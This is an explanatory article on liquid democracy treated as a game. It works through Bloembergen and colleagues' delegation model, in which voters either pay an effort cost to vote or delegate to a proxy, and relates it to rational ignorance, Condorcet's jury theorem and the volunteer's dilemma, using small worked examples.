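# Liquid democracy as a game: when voters pay to vote directly or delegate for free

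## Liquid democracy and the cost of an informed vote

In liquid democracy, each voter may either vote on an issue directly or delegate her vote to another person, who may cast it or delegate it again. Those who finally vote cast their own votes plus all the votes that have reached them. According to Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, "liquid" refers to the flow of votes along delegations, the voter's freedom to change her mind, and the range of positions between direct and representative democracy. Papasotiropoulos and Schmidt-Kraepelin note in *Liquid Democracy* that in practice the method is mostly meant for low-stakes decisions in mid-sized communities and organisations. Economists and computer scientists have studied the choice between voting and delegating as a strategic game, because voting well takes effort that delegating saves, and the value of a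 delegation depends on what other people do with it.

### How votes travel

Suppose a housing cooperative of seven members must decide whether to replace its heating system. Carla, Eva and Gus read the engineer's report and cast ballots. Ben and Dev trust Carla on technical matters and give her their votes. Ana hardly knows Carla, but she knows Ben, so she gives her vote to him, and it passes to Carla along with his. Finn gives his vote to Eva.

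| Member | Choice | Who casts the ballot | Weight of the member's own ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | delegates to Ben | Carla | none |
| Ben | delegates to Carla | Carla | none |
| Carla | votes | Carla | 4 |
| Dev | delegates to Carla | Carla | none |
| Eva | votes | Eva | 2 |
| Finn | delegates to Eva | Eva | none |
| Gus | votes | Gus | 1 |

Carla, Eva and Gus are direct voters. A voter's proxy is the first person to receive her vote, so Ana's proxy is Ben. Her final delegate is the direct voter at the end of the chain, here Carla. Much of the literature calls this person the "guru". A delegation graph is a drawing with a dot for each member and an arrow for each delegation. If Carla votes for the new heating and Eva and Gus vote against it, the proposal passes by four votes to three, although two of the three people who cast a ballot opposed it. A chain needs a direct voter at its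 end. If Carla had given her vote to Ana, then Ana, Ben and Carla would have formed a delegation cycle, a closed loop in which nobody casts a ballot.

Classical proxy voting has no chains, so Ana's vote would stop at Ben, who casts no ballot, and the cooperative would split three to three. Ana could name Carla directly, but only if she knew enough about Carla to trust her. Grossi and Nitsche (2025), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, write that one of the main advantages of chains is that a voter can rely on a peer who is no expert and takes no part in the decision, provided the peer knows whom to rely on. Company shareholders also vote by proxy, but their proxies often carry a fixed instruction to vote yes or no. Ford (2014), in *Delegative Democracy Revisited*, contrasts this with a delegate who attends the debate, weighs what comes up and then decides.

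The difference from electing representatives is larger. In a parliamentary election, citizens choose among a limited set of candidates, the winners usually serve a fixed term with one vote each, and a citizen who disagrees with her representative on a particular bill cannot vote on it herself. In liquid democracy, any voter may act as a proxy, and a proxy's voting weight depends on the number of people she represents. A voter may name different proxies for different topics and withdraw a delegation at any time. LiquidFeedback, a software platform for this kind of decision-making, also suspends a delegation automatically whenever the voter acts on an issue herself. A delegation on that platform therefore applies only when she does nothing, and is little evidence of whether she means to vote. Most mathematical models are simpler. They cover a single decision made once, and in many of them a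 voter who delegates does not also vote.

### Origins

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed something close to liquid democracy in *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884). He wanted the votes a candidate received to be that candidate's "absolute property", to use, transfer to other candidates or leave unused. Only candidates could transfer votes, though, and only to fill seats in parliament. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed that each representative's voting power should equal the number of his supporters, and that any citizen could represent himself and vote "by wire". Miller (1969), in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, imagined citizens at home computer consoles who would vote on the major issues, leave the minor ones to a proxy and dismiss that proxy whenever they liked. Neither Tullock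 nor Miller explicitly let a proxy pass votes on. In *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, Behrens (2017) thinks that Ford's *Delegative Democracy* (2002) may have been the first proposal to allow this. The name "liquid democracy" became popular in Germany through the Pirate Party movement. Behrens and three colleagues published the LiquidFeedback software in 2009, and the German Pirate Party then used it.

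### Rational ignorance

All of these proposals respond to voters' lack of time. Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, observes that citizens who tried to learn everything about every issue could do little else, and that most of their work would duplicate their neighbours'. If the engineer's report takes three hours to read, the cooperative spends 21 hours when all seven members read it and nine when only Carla, Eva and Gus do. When people vote without reading, the result is close to random or easily swayed by simplistic publicity. Even voters with firm convictions need to do the work. In Green-Armytage's example of a tax reform, a citizen may know exactly how much equality he would trade for how much growth and still be unable to tell which bill comes closest, because he does not know the tax code or how people respond to it.

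In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1957) explained why most citizens will not do this work. Information is costly even when nobody charges for it, because absorbing it takes time, and a rational person acquires more only as long as the expected return exceeds the cost. The return on political information is the benefit of seeing the right side win, multiplied by the probability that one's own vote decides the matter. A voter who would gain $1,000 from the right result and has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it should spend no more than a tenth of a cent on finding out which result is right. Downs concluded that citizens of a large democracy who know little about politics are behaving rationally, and that their ignorance is not a sign of apathy or a lack of patriotism. He made exceptions for people who enjoy being informed, expect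 a very close race, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. His argument also excludes information that people pick up without seeking it, such as from small talk or the newspaper at the barber's.

Downs recognised that this outcome is bad for everyone. A well-informed electorate forces the government to follow policies that serve the majority, but each member of that majority benefits from them whether or not she informed herself. So each has a reason to leave that work to the others.

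The strength of this argument depends on the size and balance of the electorate. If each of the other six members of the cooperative is equally likely to vote either way, they split evenly 31 per cent of the time, and the seventh member's vote decides the outcome. With 1,000 other voters, the chance of an even split is about 2.5 per cent. If each of them favours one side with probability 60 per cent, that chance drops to roughly one in 29 billion.

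Delegation seems to ease the problem in two ways. Ana gets a well-informed ballot for almost no effort, and Carla, whose four votes decide the matter alone, has much more reason to read than she would with one vote. But Downs's reasoning applies to delegating as well. A voter whose vote will almost certainly change nothing has no more reason to pick a good proxy than to study the issue. A theory of sensible delegation therefore needs the assumption that voters care about something besides the result. Green-Armytage assumes that they want their votes to express their own values as accurately as possible. Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner (2018), in *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, similarly assume that a voter wants the ballot cast on her behalf to match the option that is better for her, whether or not that option wins. This keeps Downs's cost of information but drops the tiny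 probability of being decisive. The assumption is perhaps more plausible for a committee member with a sense of duty than for the citizen Downs had in mind.

### The jury theorem

The number of people who form a judgement of their own also affects how good the group's decision is. The classic result on this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, the French philosopher and mathematician, who published it in 1785. A group chooses between two options by majority, and one of them is correct by a standard that does not depend on the vote. Condorcet's theorem rests on two assumptions:

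- *Competence.* Every voter picks the correct option with the same probability *q*, and *q* is greater than one half.
- *Independence.* Whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.

The probability of a correct majority therefore increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. With *q* = 0.6, a single voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three voters 65 per cent, a majority of seven 71 per cent and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a very large group is close to *q*, and since *q* exceeds one half, the majority is almost certainly right.

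Independence is the harder assumption to defend. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't remove the influences they share. If the engineer's report contains a mistake, members who read it carefully will tend to vote the wrong way together. One fix is to require independence only among people who face the same evidence. But the competence assumption then becomes doubtful, because a careful reader of misleading evidence is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge electorates are infallible and defend the weaker claim that larger groups tend to decide better than smaller ones.

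Delegation reduces the number of separate judgements, since the four votes that Carla carries all rest on her reading of the report. Suppose that one option is correct for the whole cooperative and that members' judgements are independent, as Condorcet assumed. If every member is right with probability 0.6, seven separate ballots produce the correct decision 71 per cent of the time. With the delegations in the table, Carla outvotes Eva and Gus whatever they do, so the cooperative is right only as often as she is, which is 60 per cent of the time. If Carla is instead right with probability 0.8 and the others with 0.6, separate ballots are correct 77 per cent of the time and the delegations 80 per cent. The two methods do equally well when Carla is right about 75 per cent of the time. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, the cooperative decides worse with the delegations than without them,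 even though each member who delegates to her replaces their own vote with one that is more likely to be correct.

### Games and equilibria

Whether Ben should read the report depends on whether Carla does, and her decision may depend on his. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. A game consists of players, each player's strategies, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. For example, two flatmates, Mia and Noor, must each decide whether to cook tonight without consulting the other. Dinner adds 10 to each flatmate's payoff no matter who makes it, and cooking subtracts 4 from the payoff of anyone who does it. The table lists Mia's payoff first.

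| | Noor cooks | Noor waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia cooks** | 6, 6 | 6, 10 |
| **Mia waits** | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. If Noor cooks, Mia's best response is to wait, which earns her 10 instead of 6. If Noor waits, Mia's best response is to cook, which earns her 6 instead of nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing only her own. The flatmates have two such equilibria in which neither randomizes: Mia cooks and Noor waits, or Noor cooks and Mia waits. The other two combinations are not equilibria, because if both cooked, either could gain 4 by waiting, and if both waited, either could gain 6 by cooking.

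A player who makes a definite choice is using a pure strategy, and one who chooses at random with fixed probabilities is using a mixed strategy. If Noor cooks with probability 0.6, Mia expects 6 from waiting (0.6 × 10) and gets 6 from cooking, so she is indifferent and may as well randomise too. When both cook with probability 0.6, neither can do better by changing, so this is a third equilibrium. It is unattractive because each flatmate expects only 6 and nobody cooks on 16 per cent of evenings. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. With only pure strategies there may be none, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who loses or draws would have done better with a different choice.

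An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily fair. In the flat where Mia always cooks, she gets 6 every evening and Noor gets 10, and we can't tell from the definition how they settled into those roles.

One person can read an engineer's report on behalf of several voters, much as one flatmate can cook for the others. But a voter has more to consider. She must decide whom to trust, and her outcome depends on how well her final delegate judges the issue and whether they both want the same thing. She also depends on people she did not choose. Ana's delegation helps her only as long as Ben passes her vote to Carla and Carla keeps reading, and Carla would also be glad to save three hours. Bloembergen and colleagues built their model to work out when it is rational for a voter in this situation to delegate.

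## What a voter gains by voting and by delegating

### Types, accuracy and proximity

In Bloembergen and colleagues' game, a group of voters faces one decision with two options, 0 and 1. A voter's type is the option that is better for her. In the housing cooperative, Ben's type is 1 if he would be better off with the new heating system and 0 if he would be better off without it. Members can differ in type, since someone who plans to move out next year may lose from an investment that takes fifteen years to pay for itself.

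No voter knows her own type for certain. If she votes directly, she picks the option that is better for her with probability *q*, her accuracy. This is at least 0.5, because she could do that well by tossing a coin. Voting with this accuracy takes effort, *e*, which is measured in the same units as accuracy. If Ben's effort is 0.15, he would accept a ballot that is 15 percentage points less likely to be right for him to avoid reading the engineer's report.

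The proximity *p* of two voters is the probability that they have the same type. If types are fixed, proximity is either 1 or 0. If types are random, Bloembergen and colleagues treat them as independent, so proximity can be calculated from each voter's probability of having a given type. For example, if the new heating is better for Ben with probability 0.9 and for Carla with probability 0.8, they have the same type with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Voters know their proximities but not the individual probabilities. Otherwise Ben could vote for the new heating without reading about it and be right nine times out of ten.

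A network determines who may delegate to whom. Ana, for instance, can delegate to Ben but not to Carla. A delegation profile lists every voter's choice either to vote or to delegate to a particular neighbour in the network.

### The payoffs

Suppose that voter *i* delegates and her vote ends up with the direct voter *j*, perhaps after several steps. The ballot is right for *i* in two cases. Either the two have the same type and *j* judges correctly, or they have opposite types and *j* makes a mistake. Adding the two probabilities gives the inherited accuracy of voter *i*:

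q∗ᵢ = qⱼ·pᵢⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)(1 − pᵢⱼ)

Multiplying the probabilities in this way is correct only if *j*'s mistakes are independent of whether the two voters' types match. The formula does not include the people between *i* and *j*, so if Ana's vote passes through Ben to Carla, Ben's accuracy and his similarity to Ana don't matter to her.

| What voter *i* does | Her payoff |
|---|---|
| votes directly | qᵢ − eᵢ |
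| delegates, and her vote reaches the direct voter *j* | qⱼ·pᵢⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)(1 − pᵢⱼ) |
| delegates, and her vote ends in a delegation cycle | 0.5 |

The voters, the probabilities of their types, the network and these payoffs together form the delegation game.

Bloembergen and colleagues add the condition that *q* − *e* is at least 0.5 for every voter. If it were lower, the voter would rather vote at random than study, and the game doesn't include random voting as a choice. The condition limits effort to at most 0.5, and to zero for a voter whose judgement is no better than chance.

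The payoff of 0.5 in a cycle has a similar basis. A voter in a cycle knows her own accuracy and has named a proxy, but no information about her type reaches the ballot box, so her ballot is equivalent to a coin toss. Counting a ballot for her better option as +1 and a ballot against it as −1 leads to the same payoff, because a random ballot then contributes zero on average, just as an uncast ballot does.

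A voter gets less than 0.5 if her final delegate judges well but probably has the opposite type, so Bloembergen and colleagues are not literally correct when they call 0.5 the lowest payoff attainable in the game. But no voter has to accept less than 0.5, because she can always vote directly.

### One voter and one possible proxy

The simplest decision is that of a voter *i* who can reach only one other person, *j*, and knows that *j* will vote directly. She should delegate if

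qⱼ·p + (1 − qⱼ)(1 − p) > qᵢ − eᵢ

and vote if the left side is smaller. Suppose Ben has an accuracy of 0.80 and an effort of 0.15, so that voting pays him 0.65. The table takes four other members in turn and gives Ben's best choice if that member votes directly and is the only one he can reach.

| Possible proxy | Accuracy | Proximity to Ben | Ben's payoff if he delegates | Ben's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
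| Carla | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | delegate |
| Gus | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 | delegate |
| Eva | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.59 | vote |
| Finn | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.34 | vote |

Delegating to Carla gives Ben a more accurate ballot than he could cast himself and saves him the effort. Gus is a worse judge than Ben, and delegating to him lowers the accuracy of Ben's ballot from 0.80 to 0.66. Delegating to Gus is still rational, by a margin of 0.01, because it saves Ben 0.15 in effort. Eva is the best judge of the four, but she so often wants a different outcome from Ben that he would rather make the effort to vote himself.

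The payoff from delegating has an equivalent form that makes these results easier to see. If *u* stands for that payoff, multiplying out the brackets gives *u* = 2qⱼp − qⱼ − p + 1, and therefore

2u − 1 = (2qⱼ − 1)(2p − 1)

A probability's edge over a coin toss is twice the probability minus 1, so a coin toss has an edge of 0 and certainty has an edge of 1. The edge that a voter inherits is the edge of her final delegate's accuracy times the edge of their proximity. For Carla, both edges are 0.8, so she inherits an edge of 0.64, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82.

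Swapping a proxy's accuracy and proximity therefore leaves the delegator's payoff unchanged. Ben would do exactly as well with a proxy whose accuracy is 0.60 and whose proximity is 0.95 as he does with Eva. Because neither edge can exceed 1, shortfalls in the two compound, and a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on the other. An accuracy of 0.75 and a proximity of 0.75 give the delegator a payoff of only 0.625. Voting directly gives Ben an edge of 0.3 after effort, so both of a proxy's edges must be greater than 0.3, and he should reject anyone whose accuracy or proximity is 0.65 or lower. When proximity is below one half, its edge is negative, and greater accuracy lowers the delegator's payoff. If Finn judged his own interests perfectly, Ben's payoff from delegating to him would drop from 0.34 to 0.30.

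### Chains of delegations

Bloembergen and colleagues call a delegation locally positive if the voter would inherit a higher accuracy than her own from her neighbour, assuming the neighbour votes directly. The definition does not include effort. Ben's delegation to Carla is locally positive (0.82 against 0.80), while his delegation to Gus is rational but not locally positive. Since nobody can inherit more accuracy than her final delegate has, a locally positive delegation always goes to a more accurate neighbour. Accuracy therefore rises at every step in a chain of such delegations, so the chain cannot form a cycle. When voters also count effort, they may delegate to less accurate people, and cycles are no longer ruled out.

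A voter who looks only at her neighbours can miss a delegation that is better for her than voting. Suppose that Ana has an accuracy of 0.85 and an effort of 0.10, and that her proximity is 0.90 to Ben and 0.95 to Carla. If Ben voted himself, Ana would inherit an accuracy of 0.74 from him, slightly less than the 0.75 she gets by voting (0.85 minus 0.10). But Ben delegates to Carla, so Ana inherits 0.86 by naming him, which is more than her own accuracy. To find this out, she needs information about Carla, whom she hardly knows.

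Bloembergen and colleagues prove that if types are independent, locally positive delegations cannot do harm when they form chains. Suppose every delegator inherits an accuracy higher than her own. If a direct voter then makes a locally positive delegation, this remains true of every delegator, including the new one.

The proof is short when written in edges. Suppose that Ben already delegates to Carla and inherits more than his own accuracy, and that Ana now makes a locally positive delegation to Ben. For each of the three, double the probability that option 1 is better for them and subtract 1, and call the results *a* for Ana, *b* for Ben and *c* for Carla. With independent types, the edge of the proximity is *ab* between Ana and Ben, *bc* between Ben and Carla, and *ac* between Ana and Carla. The first two are positive, since neither delegation would help otherwise, so *a*, *b* and *c*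 have the same sign and *ac* is positive too. The product of the first two edges is *ab*²*c*, which is at most *ac* because *b*² is at most 1. The edge Ana inherits is therefore at least *ab* times the edge Ben inherits. Ben's inherited edge is greater than the edge of his own accuracy, and even that smaller edge times *ab* is greater than the edge of Ana's own accuracy, so Ana gains from the chain.

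If types are correlated, the proof fails, and so may the result. Bloembergen and colleagues give an example with three voters and three possible combinations of types:

| Probability | Type of voter 1 | Type of voter 2 | Type of voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Voters 1 and 2 have the same type 55 per cent of the time, as do voters 2 and 3, but voters 1 and 3 have the same type only 10 per cent of the time. Their accuracies are 0.5001, 0.51 and 0.61 respectively. If voter 2 votes, voter 1 gains by delegating to her, because this raises voter 1's accuracy from 0.5001 to 0.51 × 0.55 + 0.49 × 0.45 = 0.501. Voter 2 gains by delegating to voter 3, which raises her accuracy from 0.51 to 0.511. But if both delegate, voter 3 casts voter 1's ballot, and voter 1's accuracy is 0.61 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.9 = 0.412, lower than the 0.5001 she would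 have had by voting.

The correlation causes all of the harm. If each voter kept the same individual odds but the types were independent, voters 1 and 3 would have a proximity of 0.505 and the chain would give voter 1 an accuracy of 0.5011. In the correlated case, voter 1 would take her vote back as soon as she noticed where it had gone, so the harmful chain is not an equilibrium. It can last only while she judges her proxy without checking what the proxy does.

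The gains in this example are tiny, but the pattern is familiar from politics. *The Convergence of Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy in a Social Network* (Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau, 2019) describes voters in a line from left to right, each of whom delegates to the nearest person on her right. Each voter nearly agrees with the person she chooses, yet the far left ends up with a final delegate from the far right. Correlated opinions are probably normal among people who know one another, since friends and colleagues tend to share interests for the same reasons. Bloembergen and colleagues list dropping the independence assumption as future work.

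### Objections to the payoffs

In the delegation game, voters want the ballot cast for them to match their type and do not care which option wins. Bloembergen and colleagues argue that their payoffs also apply to voters who care about the result, as long as the voting rule gives nobody a reason to lie, which is true of majority voting between two options. Their argument deals well with the worry that people might vote against their own judgement, but it does not explain why they would make the effort to improve that judgement. By Downs's argument, voters who care only about the result would hardly do so.

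The payoffs also leave out any pleasure or advantage in holding other people's votes. Zhang and Grossi (2020), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, extend the game to voters who want to vote accurately but also value power. They measure a voter's power by the probability that her presence turns a losing group into a winning one, when each of the others joins the group with probability one half. A vote counts towards a group only if the group contains the voter, her final delegate and everyone in between. If there are four voters and a proposal needs three votes, a voter to whom the other three delegate directly has a power of 1/2. If the same votes reach her through a single chain, her power is 1/4, because every vote but her own passes through the last person before her. Under the payoffs of Bloembergen and colleagues, the two arrangements are equally good for her.

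Escoffier and colleagues object that people choose delegates for many reasons, including location, culture, politics and religion. They replace accuracy and proximity with each voter's ranking of everyone who might become her final delegate, along with the options of voting herself and abstaining. *Pirates in Wonderland* (2021) keeps numerical payoffs but allows any value between 0 and 1 for having a particular person vote on one's behalf. Leaving cycles aside, the delegation game is a special case in which these values are calculated from accuracy and proximity. The general versions cover more motives but cannot explain why one person is a better delegate than another. The formula of Bloembergen and colleagues shows what happens to a delegation when the proxy becomes better informed or the two voters' interests diverge.

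The effort of voting directly is fixed in the game. Ben can read the whole report or delegate, but he cannot skim it for an hour. In *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), voters choose how much effort to make, stopping when a little more information is no longer worth the effort, and they may also learn facts from their contacts. Allowing this choice would not change the delegation game much. Suppose an hour's reading gives Ben an accuracy of 0.70 for an effort of 0.06, and three hours give him 0.80 for an effort of 0.15. He prefers three hours whatever anyone else does, because accuracy minus effort is then 0.65 rather than 0.64. The accuracy and effort in the game can therefore stand for the best amount of study available to each voter.

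In the game, voters don't study more when they carry more votes. Ben would read for the same three hours whether he voted only for himself or carried forty other votes, because those votes do not affect his payoff. A real delegate might read more carefully when others depend on her, out of duty or because her ballot is now likely to decide the result. If so, the game understates how well delegation works.

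In the delegation game, delegating is free. Bloembergen and colleagues start from the idea that delegation spares voters the duplicated effort of informing themselves. *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) points out that it takes time to find people who share one's views, and gives each voter a cost of delegating as well as a cost of voting, either of which may be the larger. In the one-voter rule, the cost of delegating would be subtracted from the left side. A cost of 0.02 for finding out what Gus thinks would be enough to make Ben vote himself. Leaving this cost out matters most in close cases like Ben's and for newcomers who know nobody. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues also expect a voter to trust her final delegate less as the chain gets longer, whereas in the delegation game length has no effect of its own.

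The assumption that voters know one another's accuracies is harder to defend. Bloembergen and colleagues adopt it for their theorems, even for people several links away, because it is standard in equilibrium theory. In their simulations, which they consider more realistic, voters know only their neighbours' accuracies. Even that is demanding, because a small error can lead a voter to the wrong choice. If Gus's accuracy were 0.65 instead of the 0.70 that Ben believes, Ben would inherit an accuracy of 0.62 by delegating to him and should have voted.

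Past ballots would tell Ben little about whether Gus shares his interests. If both voted directly on many issues and made their mistakes independently, they would cast the same ballot about 60 per cent of the time, although their interests coincide on 90 per cent of the issues. Two voters who never made mistakes but whose interests coincided on only 60 per cent of the issues would agree just as often. So Ben cannot tell from their rate of agreement whether Gus shares his interests but makes mistakes, or is an expert with other interests. In the second case, Gus would be the wrong proxy for him. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023), which deals with voters who care about the outcome, warns of a related danger: uninformed voters may unknowingly delegate to partisans. A voter who knew all her proximities would not make that mistake. There is also little evidence on how well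 real voters estimate such things, and Grossi and colleagues complain that the whole field lacks data on delegations.

People who run actual platforms have criticized the payoff of 0.5 in a cycle. On LiquidFeedback, a delegation takes effect only when the voter does not vote herself. If three friends delegate to one another in a loop and each votes on a random half of the issues, they lose their votes only when all three are absent, which happens one time in eight. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) builds a game on this practice. Each voter has a position on a line and a fixed probability of voting. She gains more the closer her final delegate is to her, and nothing if her vote is lost. Voting takes no effort in this game, so it cannot explain who makes the effort to read up on an issue. The payoff of Bloembergen and colleagues fits a single decision in which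 delegating replaces voting, and they list as future work the possibility that a voting system could do better than a coin toss for the people in a cycle.

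## Who does the work in a small group

### Two voters

Ben's choice was simple because he knew that his possible proxy would vote. When two people can delegate to each other, neither can count on that. Suppose that Hana and Ivo are the only trustees of a charity and must decide whether to renew its lease. They know that the same option is better for both, so their proximity is 1 and whoever delegates inherits the other's full accuracy. Bloembergen and colleagues write the game between two such voters as a matrix. Hana is voter 1, Ivo is voter 2, and Hana's payoff comes first in each cell.

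| | Ivo votes | Ivo delegates to Hana |
|---|---|---|
| **Hana votes** | q₁ − e₁, q₂ − e₂ | q₁ − e₁, q₁ |
| **Hana delegates to Ivo** | q₂, q₂ − e₂ | 0.5, 0.5 |

If Ivo delegates, Hana would complete a cycle by delegating too, so she does better by voting, provided that q₁ − e₁ > 0.5. If Ivo votes, she does better by delegating, provided that q₂ > q₁ − e₁. When the same is true for Ivo, each trustee wants the other to vote, and each one's best response is to do the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, and the flatmates who each hoped the other would cook are another example.

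The condition on q₂ fails if Hana is much more accurate than Ivo. If her accuracy is 0.95 and her effort is 0.05, she gets 0.90 by voting. If Ivo's accuracy is 0.80, she votes whatever he does, and he delegates. The trustees disagree about who should vote only when the more accurate one's lead in accuracy is smaller than her effort.

Now let both trustees have an accuracy of 0.8 and an effort of 0.1.

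| | Ivo votes | Ivo delegates to Hana |
|---|---|---|
| **Hana votes** | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| **Hana delegates to Ivo** | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

There are two pure equilibria. In each, one trustee votes and gets 0.7 while the other delegates and gets 0.8. If both voted, either could gain 0.1 by delegating, and if both delegated, either could gain 0.2 by voting.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which Hana and Ivo each vote with probability 2/3. If Ivo votes with probability *x*, Hana's expected payoff from delegating is 0.8*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*), or 0.5 + 0.3*x*. Voting gives her 0.7 for certain, so she is indifferent when *x* is 2/3, and the same is true for Ivo. The probability that both vote is 4/9, that exactly one votes is 4/9, and that they delegate to each other in a cycle is 1/9. Each expects a payoff of 0.7, the same payoff that voting guarantees.

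### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) described the flatmates' game for any number of players. One volunteer is enough to give everyone a benefit *U*, each volunteer loses a smaller amount *K*, and everyone gets zero if nobody volunteers. Diekmann connects the game to what the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968 as "diffusion of responsibility", in which each bystander at an emergency leaves it to somebody else to help.

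For two voters with the same type and accuracy, the delegation game is a volunteer's dilemma. Subtracting 0.5 from every payoff doesn't change either voter's best response, and it leaves a benefit of *q* − 0.5 (here 0.3) and a cost of *e* (here 0.1).

With more than two players, the two games differ slightly. In the mixed equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma with *N* players, each stays passive with probability (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N* − 1)). If the effort *K* is a third of the benefit *U*, two players each volunteer 67 per cent of the time and three players 42 per cent. The chance that nobody volunteers rises from 11 to 19 per cent. Passive players benefit from any volunteer, but a delegator has to name someone, and that person may delegate straight back to her while a third person votes. Three voters with an accuracy of 0.8 and an effort of 0.1, who pick their proxies at random, therefore vote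 more often in equilibrium than the three volunteers act, about 54 per cent of the time. Each still loses her vote in a cycle about 15 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent with two voters.

Voting also differs from calling the fire brigade when some voters are more accurate than others. The value of a delegation then depends on who casts the ballot, while a call is equally useful whoever makes it.

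### Larger groups

Suppose that any number of voters share a type and that each can delegate to any of the others. If effort is positive and *q* − *e* is above 0.5 for everyone, exactly one of them votes directly in a pure equilibrium.

In equilibrium, exactly one person votes directly. If nobody voted, every delegation would end in a cycle, and anyone could raise her payoff from 0.5 to *q* − *e* by voting. If two people voted, the less accurate one (or either, if they were equally accurate) could delegate to the other and save the effort without losing accuracy. Everyone else's vote must reach the sole voter, directly or through a chain, because anyone stuck in a cycle would do better by voting.

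Call the sole voter *i*. Each other voter *j* receives qᵢ by delegating and would get qⱼ − eⱼ by voting. Voter *i* can therefore have this role only if

qᵢ ≥ qⱼ − eⱼ for every voter *j*

This condition is also sufficient. A delegator cannot gain by naming a different proxy, because her vote would still reach *i* or end in a cycle. Nor can *i* delegate without creating a cycle. The most accurate voter always satisfies the condition, so there is at least one pure equilibrium. The route that votes take to *i* does not affect anyone's payoff, so if one delegation profile with *i* as the sole voter is an equilibrium, all such profiles are. In a group of seven, there are 16,807 of them.

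If a group has two camps with known and opposite interests, the argument applies to each camp separately, so one person votes in each. The argument does not extend to networks where some people cannot delegate to others. In those networks, several people may have to vote, and the existence of an equilibrium needs a separate proof.

To see who can be the sole voter, suppose Jun joins the charity as a third trustee and the three differ in accuracy and effort.

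| Trustee | Accuracy | Effort | Payoff from voting | Can be the sole voter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | yes |
| Ivo | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | yes |
| Jun | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 | no |

The highest payoff anyone can get by voting is 0.75, so the sole voter needs an accuracy of at least 0.75. Hana and Ivo both meet this threshold. Jun would have the least trouble reading the lease, but he can't be the sole voter because either of the others would rather vote than rely on him.

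In one equilibrium, Ivo votes and Hana delegates to him, although she is the best-informed trustee and he is the second best. She gets 0.80 by delegating and would get 0.75 by voting. Compared with the equilibrium in which she votes, Hana gains 0.05, Ivo loses 0.15 and Jun loses 0.10. Jun cannot prevent this, because even if he names Hana as his proxy, she passes his vote to Ivo. If Hana's effort dropped below 0.10, she would do better by voting than by delegating to Ivo, and only the equilibrium in which she votes would remain.

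### How a group might settle on one voter

The definition of equilibrium does not explain how Hana and Ivo learn which of them will vote. The obvious solution is to talk, and Diekmann concluded that the volunteer's dilemma has a definite answer only when the players can communicate freely.

If they do not talk but can see what the others are doing, the order in which they act may decide who votes. In some of their simulations, Bloembergen and colleagues start with everyone voting and let voters reconsider one at a time. If Hana reconsiders before Ivo, she delegates to him. Ivo could then delegate only to Jun, whose ballot is worth 0.70 to him, or back to Hana, which would create a cycle, so he votes. If Ivo reconsiders first, Hana has to vote instead, so the first to delegate has the advantage.

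A trustee may also benefit from being the last to start reading the lease. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied players who watch one another and choose how long to wait before volunteering. Each hopes somebody else will volunteer first, but waiting leaves them worse off. Trustees who leave the lease unread until the night before the meeting are playing this game.

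In the mixed equilibrium, the trustee who can vote with less effort votes less often. This is the opposite of what people might naturally expect if they had to choose at the same time without talking and used the difference in effort as a clue about who will act. Suppose that Hana and Ivo are both trustees with an accuracy of 0.8, and that voting takes effort of 0.03 for her and 0.15 for him. Voting gives Hana 0.77, so she is indifferent only if Ivo votes with probability 0.9. Voting gives Ivo 0.65, so he is indifferent only if Hana votes with probability 0.5.

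Real people behaved differently in an experiment. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave students in Mannheim versions of the volunteer's dilemma with unequal costs. In one two-player version, the players had the same ratios of cost to benefit as Hana and Ivo. There, 95 per cent of the students with the low cost volunteered, but only 19 per cent of those with the high cost did. This fits the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an outcome that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. In groups of five, having the lowest cost made much less difference. About 30 per cent of students volunteered when they alone had a lower cost, roughly as many as when everyone's cost was the same, although the difference in cost was also smaller in these groups.

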